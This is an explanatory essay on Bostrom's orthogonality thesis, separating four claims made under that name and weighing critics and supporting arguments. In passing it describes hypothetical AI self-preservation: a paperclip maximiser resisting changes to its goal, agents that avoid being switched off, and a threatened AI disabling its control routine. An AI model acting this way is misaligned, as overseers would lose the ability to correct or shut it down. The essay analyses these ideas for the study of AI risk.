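# The orthogonality thesis and its common misreadings, from human crime to current AI systems

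## What the orthogonality thesis says

The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any ultimate goal, so a machine could be far cleverer than any human being and still care only about making paperclips. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, named the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), a paper in the journal *Minds and Machines*. He was writing about superintelligence, meaning an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. The thesis has since become a standard premise in arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous, and people who reject those arguments often dispute it.

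The thesis plays a fairly small part in arguments that AI could lead to catastrophe. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Tarsney (2025) sets out one of these arguments step by step. The thesis contributes only the point that training a system to be very good at reasoning about means and ends "doesn't guarantee" that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare, the objective moral good or a dislike of power. The argument also needs other premises to reach catastrophe, for instance that developers will find it hard to be sure they have given a system the goals they intended. Tarsney is unsure how much weight the whole argument deserves.

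### Intelligence, goals and possible minds

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, whatever the ends are. In everyday use, the word often also covers good judgement about what is worth doing, so people might call a man a fool for spending his life counting sand. In Bostrom's sense, the man is intelligent if he goes about it well, by inventing better instruments, foreseeing the tides and persuading someone to fund the work.

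Bostrom avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers define it to include standards for what a person should want. He takes his example from the British philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except for any that will fall on a future Tuesday. The man would therefore choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit argued that this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because his point is only that the man could still predict and plan without fault, and so could be highly intelligent in the sense Bostrom means.

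A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps achieve another goal. An agent whose final goal is to make paperclips will also want steel wire, but only because paperclips are made from it. If a better material turned up, the agent would lose interest in steel.

Decision theory has a compact way of writing this down. Tarsney represents an agent's final goals by a utility function *u*, which gives each possible final outcome a number: the higher the number, the more the agent wants that outcome. A strategy *s* leads to each outcome *o* with some probability, and the agent follows whichever strategy has the highest expected utility:

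EU(*s*) = Σ P(*o* | *s*) × *u*(*o*)

Intelligence is roughly the ability to get the probabilities right and to find good strategies. The final goal is *u*. Nothing in the formula restricts what *u* can be, and Tarsney points out that maximising expected utility is compatible with any ranking of outcomes. The formula makes the thesis easy to grasp but does not prove it, because describing an agent this way already assumes that its goal and its reasoning are separate. A critic can reply that real minds are not divided like this.

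The space of possible minds is the set of all minds that could exist. It includes the minds that evolved on Earth, any that evolved elsewhere, those that evolution could have produced but didn't, and every form of AI that anyone might build. Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, credits the phrase to the British philosopher Aaron Sloman.

Bostrom pictures human minds as a small, tight cluster in the space of possible minds. Hannah Arendt, the political philosopher, and Benny Hill, the slapstick comedian, seem vastly different only because people judge the difference by comparison with other people. Bostrom suggests that an observer who saw their brains side by side might not be able to tell whose was whose. Under a microscope the brains would look even more alike, with the same cortical layers, types of neuron and chemicals. He concedes in a footnote that differences too small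 to see can matter a great deal to how a brain works.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI theorist whose work Bostrom draws on, gives a similar map in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, with humanity as a tiny dot. He writes that two AI designs might be less like each other than a person is like a petunia. He also argues that, even among minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer, a claim about *all* of them has some two-to-the-trillionth chances to be false, while a claim that *at least one* has a certain property has that many chances to be true. The orthogonality thesis, in Bostrom's wording, is the second, safer kind of claim, since it requires only that some possible agent have each pairing of intelligence and goal. But Yudkowsky's reasoning applies equally well to almost any property of a mind, so it gives no special insight into goals. It also doesn't help predict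 which minds will actually exist.

### The 2012 statement

Bostrom states the thesis as follows: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can ..." He explains that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal".

"Orthogonal" means "at right angles", and the name refers to the axes of an imagined graph. The vertical axis is intelligence, from dim to superintelligent, and the horizontal axis is final goals, placed in an arbitrary order because they have no natural one. Each point represents an agent with a particular level of intelligence and a particular final goal. Because the axes are at right angles, moving up the intelligence axis does not involve moving along the goal axis.

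The thesis is that nearly every point on a graph of intelligence against final goals represents a possible agent. Bostrom's examples are deliberately odd. One agent's sole final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. Another wants to calculate decimal places of pi indefinitely. A third wants to maximise the number of paperclips in its future light cone, the whole region of space and time that it could ever affect. Near the bottom of the intelligence axis, the paperclip agent bends wire clumsily at a bench. Higher up, it runs a factory and negotiates hard over steel prices. Much higher, it does original research in metallurgy and takes over whole industries, still for the sake of paperclips. One can also hold intelligence fixed and vary the goal, moving from the paperclip agent to an equally able sand-counter to an equally able agent that wants to cure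 diseases.

The graph does not show how many agents sit at each point, or how likely anyone is to build one. Some of the later wording makes this less clear. *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 book, describes intelligence and final goals as "independent variables", in a passage that *Mammalian Value Systems* (2016) reproduces. In statistics, independence means that knowing one quantity tells you nothing about the other, which would be a claim about some actual population of agents. Bostrom again explains the phrase as meaning only that any level of intelligence *could* go with any final goal. Readers have since interpreted the thesis in several different ways, and the loose phrasing probably contributed.

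Bostrom's 2012 paper argues for the thesis only briefly. He mainly observes that an agent can search intelligently for the best plan for any goal. He adds that David Hume's view of motivation would support the thesis, but he does not rely on it.

### The mistake behind the thesis

Before stating the thesis, Bostrom warns against anthropomorphism, the habit of reading human traits into things that are not human. People say that a vending machine is taking a long time to think about their hot chocolate, or that the car did not want to start. The habit is harmless in these cases but riskier with a machine that really can reason, because people may assume that it also has the rest of human psychology.

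He borrows an illustration from Yudkowsky. Covers of old science-fiction magazines sometimes showed a bug-eyed alien monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress, though there is no obvious reason why a giant insect with an evolutionary history wholly unlike ours would find a human woman attractive. In his essay *Mind Projection Fallacy*, Yudkowsky argues that the artist never considered this. The artist saw attractiveness as a property of the woman herself, like her height or weight, and so took for granted that the monster would notice it. He did not reason that all minds are wired alike and that the monster must therefore share his tastes. But attraction depends on who is looking. Yudkowsky takes the name of the error from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who used it for people who mistake features of their own minds for features of the world.

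*Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, a page on the companion site to the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, adds an account of why the error comes so easily. Human beings evolved to predict other human beings, and they do it by putting themselves in the other person's shoes. The method works when the shoes are similar. It fails without warning when they are not, because the answer it returns feels like an observation about the other mind. (The magazines, the page notes, never showed men carrying off scantily clad giant bugs.)

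Someone who feels sure that a superintelligence would find paperclips pointless may be repeating the artist's mistake, by treating pointlessness as a property of paperclips that any clever observer would detect. The comparison is limited because hardly anyone believes that all minds must recognise sexual attractiveness, while plenty of serious philosophers believe something like that about moral goodness. The magazine cover example undermines careless inferences from human wants to machine wants, but it does not settle whether all minds must recognise moral goodness.

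Bostrom thinks that an AI could be much stranger than the alien. The alien is a product of evolution, so it would not be surprising if it cared about food, temperature, injury, predators or its young. If it came from a social species, it might feel loyalty to its group and resent free-riders. An artificial mind need not care about any of these things for their own sake, "not even to the slightest degree".

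In February 1996, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue offered a pawn to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, who later described this as "a wonderful and extremely human move". Deep Blue had found the move by searching through enormous numbers of positions. The *If Anyone Builds It* page points out that the program had no enjoyment of chess and no desire to prove itself, though a rising human player who suddenly lost those motives would be crippled. A performance that looks human can therefore be a poor guide to whether human drives produced it. Deep Blue could only play chess, so the case does not establish that a *general* intelligence could do without human drives too.

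Bostrom was making the same point years before he named the thesis. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) says that artificial intellects "need not have humanlike motives". Its first example is comforting, since it says that although humans are rarely willing slaves, a superintelligence could have serving humanity as its highest goal, with no wish to revolt or free itself. People who expect any clever machine to resent its masters are anthropomorphising as well.

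His other example in that passage, now famous, is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which would resist any attempt to change that goal. Later in the paper, Bostrom describes how a well-meaning team of programmers might create such a machine by making a big mistake in designing its goal system. The machine, which isn't malicious either, turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Paperclips suit the example because they are harmless and dull. The wiki entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* generalises the example to any AI that values something humans would consider almost worthless.

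The 2003 paper also separates moral knowledge from motivation. Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence could do ethics better than people can, to the extent that ethics is a matter of reasoning and weighing evidence. But its designers would specify its initial motivations, and he thought humanity's entire future might depend on how well they did so.

### What "more or less" leaves out

The phrase "more or less" appears twice in the 2012 restatement because Bostrom recognised some exceptions.

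One limit is memory. A very unintelligent system may be unable to have very complex motivations, since they take up memory. A thermostat can keep a room at twenty degrees, but it can't store the goal of a just society. This would rule out some combinations of low intelligence and complex goals, but a superintelligent system would still have room for both complex and simple goals.

Another qualification concerns what it takes to have a goal at all. Bostrom notes that a set of motivations may need to be "functionally integrated with the agent's decision-processes". If a programmer adds a text file containing the words "promote world peace" to a chess engine, and no part of the engine ever reads the file, the engine has not acquired that goal. A goal has to guide what the system does, which takes processing power and perhaps some intelligence. This requirement, too, mainly limits weak systems.

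The exception for minds that can alter themselves is different because it applies even to the most intelligent minds. Bostrom's example is an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid. Such a mind could exist, but it might not stay intelligent for long, since it would use its intelligence to make itself stupid.

Bostrom treats all of these exceptions as minor, which seems right for the limits on memory and integration. The exception for self-altering minds deserves more than the single sentence he gives it. If it covers only eccentric cases, such as the wish to be stupid, the thesis loses very little. But if highly intelligent minds generally rewrote their final goals, and tended to rewrite them in the same direction, the exception would remove most of what makes the thesis interesting. Bostrom argues later in the paper that an agent usually has reason to protect its final goals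 from change, though he lists several situations in which it might change them deliberately. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) challenge the thesis on this point in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. They add that their counterexamples depend on the agent's environment, and so do not refute the claim that each pairing is possible in some environment.

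The paper's fourth footnote further limits the thesis. Bostrom writes there that the thesis implies that nearly every pairing of a goal with a level of intelligence is "logically possible", meaning that an agent with that pairing can be described without contradiction. Giving a superintelligence a chosen goal could still be very hard in practice, even for people who already knew how to build the intelligence.

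The footnote mentions both arbitrary and "human-respecting" goals, so nobody can use the thesis to argue that either a friendly superintelligence or a paperclip maximiser would be easy to make. Elsewhere in the paper, Bostrom holds that simple goals, such as counting sand, would be easier to build into an AI than a human-like set of values. He barely argues for this engineering claim, and it could be wrong without affecting the thesis. He also denies that the thesis makes an AI's behaviour unpredictable, and names several ways one might predict it.

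### The separate thesis about means, and Bostrom's conclusion

People often conflate orthogonality with instrumental convergence, a companion claim in the paper. This is the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival, because those means help with almost any goal. For example, a machine designed to make paperclips and one designed to compute digits of pi would both achieve more if nobody switched them off. Bostrom developed the idea from earlier work by Stephen Omohundro, and it is still disputed. Tarsney cites recent doubts from the philosophers J. Dmitri Gallow and David Thorstad about whether power is one of the convergent goals.

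Bostrom draws a modest conclusion from orthogonality alone, which is that we "cannot blithely assume" a superintelligence will share the final values that people associate with wisdom and intellectual development. These values include scientific curiosity, benevolent concern for others, spiritual contemplation, indifference to material possessions, a taste for refined culture or for simple pleasures, and humility. He does not predict that a superintelligence will lack them, and he allows that people might, with deliberate effort, build one that has them, or one that values human welfare or moral goodness. But he thinks it is "no less possible", and probably easier, to build one that places final value only on the decimals of pi.

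## Four different claims made under the same name

Four people could all say they accept the orthogonality thesis, and all give the paperclip maximiser as their example, without noticing that they mean different things. The first means that a highly intelligent agent devoted to paperclips could exist (the possibility claim). The second means that such an agent could be just as capable, and just as simple, as one with a more sensible goal (the no-extra-difficulty claim). The third means that the AI systems people actually build have a substantial chance of ending up with goals that are bad for people (the likelihood claim). The fourth means that you can't infer anything about what an agent wants from how intelligent it is (the no-correlation claim).

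### Whether the combinations can exist

The possibility claim, which Bostrom wrote down in 2012, is that for almost any pairing of an intelligence level with a final goal, some possible agent has both. Yudkowsky states it as "there exists at least one possible agent such that..." in *Orthogonality Thesis*, a wiki entry he edits with others. He adds that the claim need not hold for every way of building an agent. For example, AIXI-tl, a theoretical design for a very powerful learner, can care only about its own sensory data, such as a reward signal, and nobody could easily rework it to care about making enormous diamonds. This doesn't count against the claim, because some other design might care about diamonds.

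Taken literally, though, the claim is false, as Armstrong acknowledges in *General Purpose Intelligence*, a paper defending the thesis. Like Bostrom, he makes an exception for agents that want to be less intelligent, and he adds that it is hard to see how such an agent could have become intelligent in the first place. An agent also cannot function if its goal takes five planets' worth of material to describe, or if it needs twenty years each time it checks what its goal is. Armstrong therefore defends the claim only for goals that are not unmanageably complex and do not refer to the agent's own intelligence.

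*How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) takes the objection further. Bostrom called the constraints "weak" in 2012 and dropped the word in his 2014 book, and the essay argues that, strictly speaking, they defeat the thesis. This is right as a matter of counting. An agent with *n* bits of memory can store at most 2^*n* different goals, while infinitely many goals can be described, so nearly all of them are too big for any particular agent. But the goals in this debate, such as "make paperclips", take up very little memory, and a claim limited to goals of manageable size still contradicts the idea that intelligence forces an agent to be good.

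To refute the restricted claim, a critic would have to show that there is a large class of manageable goals that no highly intelligent agent could have. Armstrong points out that for even one such goal, the critic would have to believe that no efficient algorithm with that goal could exist in the real world, that a society with a million years, huge resources and a strong desire to design one would fail, and that no training or evolutionary pressure could ever produce one. Nobody has met a highly intelligent agent whose goal is to count sand, but that is very weak evidence that none could exist, since nobody has tried to make one.

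Armstrong also distinguishes two positions a critic might take about the superintelligences people could design. "Incompleteness" is the claim that there are large categories of goals none of them could have. "Convergence" is the claim that all of them would have one of a small set of goals. Incompleteness is enough to contradict the thesis, but people more often argue about convergence, which is much harder to defend.

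### Whether an odd goal is a handicap

The no-extra-difficulty claim, which Yudkowsky calls the strong form of the thesis, is that an intelligent agent can pursue a goal with "no extra difficulty or complication" beyond the difficulty of the goal itself. This means that an agent with a strange goal is not only possible but need not be impaired by having that goal.

He explains it with aliens who offer a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble figuring out how to make many paperclips, and they would still remember to harvest food and eat. The claim is that an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake can be at least as good at making them as people, or a superintelligent version of people, would be if the aliens were paying. The claim doesn't imply that an agent could achieve an impossible goal, such as making the number of apples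 on a table both even and odd, because nobody could do that for the aliens' money either.

Suppose, however, that a paperclip maximiser could function only with a blind spot that kept it from noticing how pointless paperclips are, and that the blind spot also made it worse at science. A superintelligence that made paperclips for pay would not need the blind spot and would outperform the maximiser. Yudkowsky accepts that this would refute the strong form. The possibility claim would survive, because the impaired maximiser could still exist. He also says it would count against the strong form if every goal except kindness to all sapient life were especially hard to keep or to build into successors.

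*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay that attacks the thesis, proposes a handicap of roughly this kind. An agent has to keep translating "paperclip", a rough human idea about bent wire, as its understanding of physics changes. The essay suggests that this would put it at a disadvantage to rivals that simply seek more capability. But an agent making paperclips for pay would have to do the same translating, so the extra work comes from the goal itself, and Yudkowsky's claim already allows for that. The essay also mentions the effort of resisting changes to the goal, which would be evidence against the claim if it proved to be a serious and unavoidable burden.

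### Whether a pairing must work in every environment

Bostrom wrote that intelligence and goals "can freely vary", and Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström noticed an ambiguity in the phrase. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, they separate two versions of the thesis:

- Strong: in any environment, almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal.
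- Weak: for almost any such pairing, there are some environments in which the two are compatible.

Many of their counterexamples to the strong version concern promises. Suppose an AI wants Alice to be nice to it and offers her a reward. Once she has been nice, the AI gains nothing by paying her. Alice can foresee this, so she isn't nice. The AI would serve its original goals better if it could visibly change them so that it cared about keeping its word. The three authors expect such changes to depend on how intelligent the agent is, so its goals would depend partly on its intelligence.

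How much an agent would change its goals depends on how powerful the agents around it are. If it is by far the most powerful, it need not worry about how others treat it, and the three authors accept that the thesis applies in full. If it faces a few agents powerful enough to matter, the authors think it will probably make some changes. If it has many closely matched rivals, and doing slightly worse than them is likely to be fatal, the authors expect it to abandon almost all of its original goals for ones that help it survive. In their paper's opening story, a paperclip maximiser bargains and fights with alien superintelligences for ages, and by the end paperclips make up only a small percentage of what it cares about.

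"Compatible" has to mean something like "able to last" here, because the AI in the story has both human-level intelligence and a pure desire for paperclips for a time, so the two do exist together in that environment. Armstrong avoids the problem by discussing only possible states, and he declines to argue that intelligence and goals can vary freely over time. Miller and his co-authors acknowledge that their examples could instead be classed as exceptions to the rule that agents protect their goals. They count the examples against orthogonality because an agent's decision to change its goals usually depends on its intelligence.

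*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) illustrates what is at stake with a picture, partly credited to Armstrong, of an AI's final goal moving through the space of all possible goals as the AI revises it. The question is where the goal could come to rest. If the orthogonality thesis is true of this process, it could rest almost anywhere. At the other extreme, it could rest only at the goal that an objectively true morality prescribes. There could also be a moderate number of resting places. In that case, designers could not give a superintelligence just any goal, but they could try to start it close enough to a good one that it would settle there.

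The word "strong" has different meanings in this literature. Yudkowsky uses it for the claim that odd goals bring no extra difficulty, while Miller and colleagues use it for a claim about every environment. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* uses it mainly for the idea that a fixed, simple goal would survive competition and self-improvement.

### Whether AI systems will probably have bad goals

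The likelihood claim is that the AI systems people actually build, which are a tiny part of the space of possible minds, have a substantial chance of having goals that are bad for people. The claim isn't exact until we specify which systems it covers and how large a chance counts as substantial. The possibility claim gives it very little support, just as we can predict almost nothing about what people will type from the fact that a keyboard can produce almost any string of letters.

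Armstrong writes that the first AIs will come from a specific team, with specific methods and goals in mind, and that their training will probably focus on a narrow target in the space of goals. He thinks the relevance of the thesis for those designers is "mainly limited to a warning" that intelligence won't guarantee good goals. Even supposing that agents with most possible goals would tend to seek power, Tarsney concludes only that developers shouldn't be *extremely* confident, before deploying an agent, that it won't seek power.

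A writer can easily move from the thesis to a stronger claim without noticing. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) introduces the thesis as a claim about which goals are compatible with intelligence, and soon concludes that "Beneficial goals will not emerge automatically as the system gets smarter." This follows if "not automatically" means "not necessarily". But if it means that good goals won't appear unless someone deliberately puts them there, it is a prediction that the thesis doesn't support. The review advises people to design an AI to have goals they approve of, which is sensible on either reading.

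Critics can make the same mistake in the other direction. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) dismisses scenarios in which AI systems develop dangerous instrumental goals as "highly unrealistic", arguing that they assume "an absolute separation" between intelligence and values. It claims that evolved intelligence is tied to values from the start, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. That may be true of organisms, and it could matter for predicting an AI that developed in a similar way, but it doesn't show that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is impossible. The scenarios also require only a system that is both capable and badly motivated, not a complete separation between intelligence and values.

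*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* separates two claims more clearly. It concedes "logical orthogonality", the claim that a genius paperclip maximiser exists somewhere in the space of possible designs, but rejects "empirical orthogonality", the claim that arbitrary dumb goals would remain a plausible outcome after realistic training, competition and self-modification. It also lists findings that would count against its view, such as capable models that keep their literal training targets through major changes in how they understand the world, or self-modifying systems that protect whatever goals they inherited.

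Even if the essay is right, the likelihood claim could still be true. The essay predicts that the winning systems will pursue ever more intelligence, and says this does not guarantee that they will be compatible with human beings. A machine whose only goal was to become more intelligent could be as bad for people as one whose only goal was to make paperclips. Evidence against the likelihood claim would have to show that the systems turn out benign, and would have to come from training methods, developers' aims and how the systems behave.

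### Whether intelligence tells you anything about goals

The no-correlation claim can be written as an equation. For every goal *g* and every level of intelligence *i*,

P(*g* | *i*) = P(*g*)

The left side is the probability that an agent has goal *g*, given that its intelligence is *i*. The right side is the probability that it has goal *g* when its intelligence is unknown. If the two are always equal, then learning that an agent is superintelligent should not change anyone's estimate of what it wants.

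Hardly anyone defends this claim explicitly, but the wording of several texts suggests it. *Orthogonality thesis*, Pablo's wiki entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, begins by describing intelligence and motivation as "not mutually interdependent", but the next sentence says only that an agent could in principle combine any level of ability with any ultimate goals. Armstrong opens his paper with famous scientists, among them the humanitarian Darwin, the vindictive Newton and Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician who became a bomber. He says that intelligence and ethics seem "orthogonal" in these people, and explains the word as "varying independently of each other, to some extent". But these hand-picked examples can show only that brilliance and vindictiveness sometimes go together, not how often, and they include nobody of ordinary intelligence for comparison.

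In its exact form, the no-correlation claim is easy to refute, because any reliable difference in goals between more and less intelligent agents is a counterexample. Bostrom's exception for very simple systems is one, since those systems can't have complex goals. Goals that rest on mistakes are another. For example, wanting above all to please the spirit in the village well is presumably rarer among agents that know there is no spirit.

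The way people build AI could also create a correlation. Bostrom points out that if designers can engineer an AI's goals, we can predict those goals from what the designers want. If the teams that could build the most intelligent systems were also the best at giving them the intended goals, intelligence would predict goals even though no law of nature connected the two. Someone could claim instead that the correlation is weak, but they would need to say which population they mean and offer data about it.

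### Why the word "orthogonal" misleads

The name causes some of the confusion. In statistics, "orthogonal" often means "uncorrelated", so a reader who knows that usage will naturally take the thesis to be the no-correlation claim. Bostrom was referring to the axes of his graph, which are at right angles wherever the points fall. A graph of people's heights and weights also has perpendicular axes, but its points slope upwards because taller people tend to be heavier.

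An invented population of 1,000 agents makes the difference plain. Half are highly intelligent and half are not, and each has either benign or malign goals:

| | Benign | Malign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly intelligent | 499 | 1 | 500 |
| Not highly intelligent | 1 | 499 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The phi coefficient, φ, measures how closely two yes-or-no traits go together. It is 0 when there is no association and 1 when the match is perfect. To calculate it, multiply the two numbers on each diagonal, subtract one product from the other, and divide by the square root of the product of the row and column totals:

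φ = (499 × 499 − 1 × 1) / √(500 × 500 × 500 × 500) = 249,000 / 250,000 = 0.996

Intelligence predicts goals almost perfectly in this example, so the no-correlation claim is false. An agent picked at random has a 50% chance of being benign, but one picked from the highly intelligent half has a 99.8% chance. Yet every combination of intelligence and goals exists, and a single malign genius is enough to show that malign geniuses are possible. Even without that agent, the possibility claim could still be true, because an agent can be possible without anyone having built it.

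Now take another 1,000 agents, again half highly intelligent and half not. In each half, 250 want to count sand and 250 want to make paperclips. The two products are equal, so φ is 0, and knowing an agent's intelligence doesn't help you guess its goal. But no agent in this population wants to calculate pi, cure diseases or do anything else. The zero correlation gives no reason to think that a highly intelligent agent could have those goals, so it does not establish the possibility claim.

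Zero correlation doesn't establish the likelihood claim either. If each half contained 495 benign agents and 5 malign ones, φ would again be 0, and 99% of the agents would be benign however intelligent they were. Inferring from zero correlation that AI will probably be dangerous requires the further premise that most of the goals in the relevant population are bad.

Whether intelligence and goals are related also depends on which population of minds is considered. Two dice land independently, but among the throws that total seven, the number on one die fixes the number on the other. Similarly, intelligence and goals could be unrelated across all possible minds and still be closely related among the minds that people build.

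### The charge of defending one claim and using another

An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum accuses people who worry about AI of switching between these claims. It calls this a motte-and-bailey argument, in which someone makes a bold claim (the bailey) and retreats to a safe one (the motte) when the bold claim is attacked.

The author considers it safe to claim that almost any motivation could in theory go with high intelligence. A stronger claim is that AI has a substantial chance of being unfriendly, which the author finds plausible but thinks needs its own evidence. An even stronger claim is that intelligence and motivation have almost no relationship, from which people conclude that AI will almost certainly be incompatible with human beings. The author doesn't think Bostrom or Armstrong meant to mislead anyone, but thinks their language made people likely to confuse these claims.

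The essay focuses on Armstrong's statement that high intelligence "provides extremely little constraint on what final goals an agent could have". It interprets this as meaning that very few pairings of intelligence and goals are impossible, but says readers will more naturally take it to mean that an intelligent agent is about equally likely to have any goal. This criticism seems a little harsh, given the words "could have". The essay has a better case against Armstrong's conclusion that people "cannot rely on the agent being moral just because it is superintelligent". People rely on many things that are not certain, so this sounds like a warning about how likely the agent is to be immoral, though his arguments concern what is possible. He argues at length against the view that all superintelligences people design *must* end up with one of a few goals. Even if all those arguments succeed,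 such superintelligences could still have a strong tendency to end up with one of those goals.

In a later addition, the author gives three more examples. David Denkenberger and colleagues wrote, in a paper comparing the value of work on resilient foods and work on AI, that an AI's goals "are essentially arbitrary", and cited Bostrom. In *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill described one AI rapidly improving itself until it far surpasses humanity, and wrote, "Almost certainly, its aims would not be the same as humanity's aims." Robert Miles, who makes popular videos about AI safety, asked in a comment why anyone should expect to hit a tiny target in an enormous space without a specific reason.

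Denkenberger's sentence is the clearest case, because it cites Bostrom for a stronger claim than he made. MacAskill was predicting what would happen in one scenario, and an AI's aims could differ from humanity's even if intelligence and goals were closely related. Miles argued for the likelihood claim on the grounds that few of the possible goals are good. His argument may be a bad one, but he did not fall back on the possibility claim when he made it.

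The author also ran two small polls. In one, 14 of 16 people said the thesis implies "no relationship or only an extremely weak relationship" between intelligence and goals. Someone then pointed out that they might have taken "no relationship" to mean that neither strictly implies the other, which is close to the possibility claim. In the other poll, which was worded differently, 10 of 13 people chose options describing theoretical possibility, but an early commenter had said the statistical reading was clearly false, and the author presumes this put people off choosing it.

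The two polls gave opposite results, with 88% apparently choosing the no-correlation reading in one and 77% choosing the possibility reading in the other. The author's best guess is that between 20% and 80% of effective altruists who know the thesis read it as a claim of independence. Such small polls can't narrow that range much, but they suggest that many people have no settled reading, since the wording of the question seems to have affected the answers so much.

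The author concludes that the thesis, properly understood, is so weak that it has almost no practical relevance, and that people should rarely, if ever, mention it. The natural reply is that many people deny even the weak claim. Armstrong foresaw the complaint that the thesis was trivial, and admitted that someone who thinks there are no objective moral facts might find it too obvious to need defending. But he found it "surprisingly common" for people to argue that any sufficiently intelligent being would have to behave morally. He cites András Kornai, who starts from the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that every agent must respect the freedom and well-being of all the others. He also cites Mark Waser, who thought that AI systems satisfying some mild conditions would be drawn towards a particular morality.

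Yudkowsky has similar opponents in mind when he contrasts the thesis with "inevitabilist" views. On one of these, an AI built to make paperclips would think about its goal, reject it as stupid and come to value all sapient life. If the possibility claim is true, nobody can count on that, and developers who make a mistake with an AI's goals can't expect the AI to correct it just because it is intelligent. The essay accepts that the thesis is useful against this kind of complacency. But the thesis doesn't answer someone who expects AI to be benign because developers want it to be and have methods that work, since that person never said that a malign superintelligence was impossible.

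## Arguments that high intelligence can serve almost any goal

The simplest argument for the possibility claim starts from what a planner does. A planner predicts what would happen under each policy it could follow, where a policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. It then scores the predicted outcomes and picks the policy with the highest expected score:

π* = argmax over π of E[*U*(outcome) | π]

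Here π is a policy, E is an average weighted by probability, and "argmax" means the policy that makes that average largest. *U* is the utility function, which represents the final goal. Predicting and searching are the parts that take intelligence, and the method for both is the same whatever *U* is. A designer could replace *U* with another utility function and leave everything else unchanged.

### One planning problem, two goals

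Suppose a planner looks after 100 wilting tomato plants. The soil is either too dry or waterlogged, and the planner gives each a 50% chance. If the soil is dry, 90 plants will live with watering and 20 without. If it is waterlogged, 10 will live with watering and 80 without. The planner can also test the soil first, with no downside.

| Policy | Expected plants alive | Expected plants dead |
|---|---|---|
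| Water | 50 | 50 |
| Don't water | 50 | 50 |
| Test, then water only if the soil is dry | 85 | 15 |
| Test, then water only if the soil is waterlogged | 15 | 85 |

A planner that wants live plants and a planner that wants dead ones will both test the soil first, although neither cares about soil for its own sake. The first will then give the plants what they need, and the second will do the reverse. Both rely on the same botany and arithmetic, and each expects a score of 85.

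A common objection is that a paperclip maximiser would be a poor scientist because it would be curious only about paperclips. Yudkowsky replies that anyone who says this is claiming to know a better way of making paperclips than the agent does. If studying electromagnetism would eventually lead to more paperclips, an agent at least as clever as the objector would notice that too, and would study it.

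Some goals are harder to swap in than others. Counting dead plants is as easy as counting live ones, but Yudkowsky considers an agent whose goal is to make a scrambled code computed from the state of the whole universe equal zero as often as possible. Nobody knows how to do this, so the agent could not make progress however well it planned. He also excludes goals that dictate how the agent must think, such as making paperclips for some ultimate reason other than valuing paperclips.

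A more serious limit is that the argument describes a machine that stores its goal separately from the rest of its program. Armstrong says the thesis would be "trivially true" of such an AI, but he sets the case aside because neural networks, evolved programs and human beings don't have a separate utility function that someone could remove. One workable design is enough to support the possibility claim, but forecasts depend heavily on whether trained systems resemble that design.

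### The aliens who pay for paperclips

Yudkowsky extends the argument to minds that, like people's, have no separate component for goals. In his story, aliens pay people a fortune for every paperclip they make. The money would give people a reason to work out the metallurgy, but it wouldn't help them do it. An agent that simply wanted paperclips could therefore go through the same reasoning without being paid.

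Almost everyone would accept that people could plan well for pay. The argument depends mainly on a further premise, that whatever one mind can do well as a means, some other mind could do equally well as an end. Someone might doubt this because hired people also have other motives, such as pride, friendship and wanting to go home. Perhaps a mind needs a mixture like this and couldn't function with paperclips as its only goal. The tomato example gives some reason to think otherwise, since a useful habit such as checking the facts reappeared as a means to both goals. But the story about the aliens doesn't rule out this worry.

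Armstrong points out that holding a gun to someone's head doesn't change how intelligent they are, but it can make them put enormous effort into almost any task. He suggests building a machine that works the same way. One part would be a human-level AI that values its own survival, and the other would be a simple routine that measures progress towards some goal and threatens to erase the AI if it falls short. The machine as a whole would then pursue that goal.

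This is a less convincing example of a mind that *wants* the goal. The threatened part would be better off disabling the routine, and would presumably try to. Armstrong expects that if this part were anything like a human, it would soon adopt the goal as its own, as some hostages come to side with their captors. This would solve the problem only for minds that work like ours.

### Hume on belief and desire

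The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs alone could not change what someone wants. On his view, an agent that wanted paperclips would not come to want something else just by learning a new fact. A woman who believes it is raining will take an umbrella only if she also wants to stay dry. In the same way, Hume thought, a belief about what is good won't move anyone who lacks a suitable desire.

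Bostrom uses this view against a particular objection. The objection is that enough intelligence would bring certain beliefs, and that these beliefs would necessarily produce certain motives. If Hume was right, the beliefs could arrive and the motives need not follow. But philosophers still argue about whether he was right, so Bostrom gives three ways in which the thesis could hold even if he was wrong:

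- A belief might motivate an agent a little, while a strong enough standing desire overrode it. A paperclip maximiser might feel some pull towards sparing a forest and cut it down anyway.
- Intelligence, however high, might not bring the particular beliefs that motivate by themselves.
- Someone might build a system so alien that it had nothing like human beliefs or desires, and give it any goal they chose.

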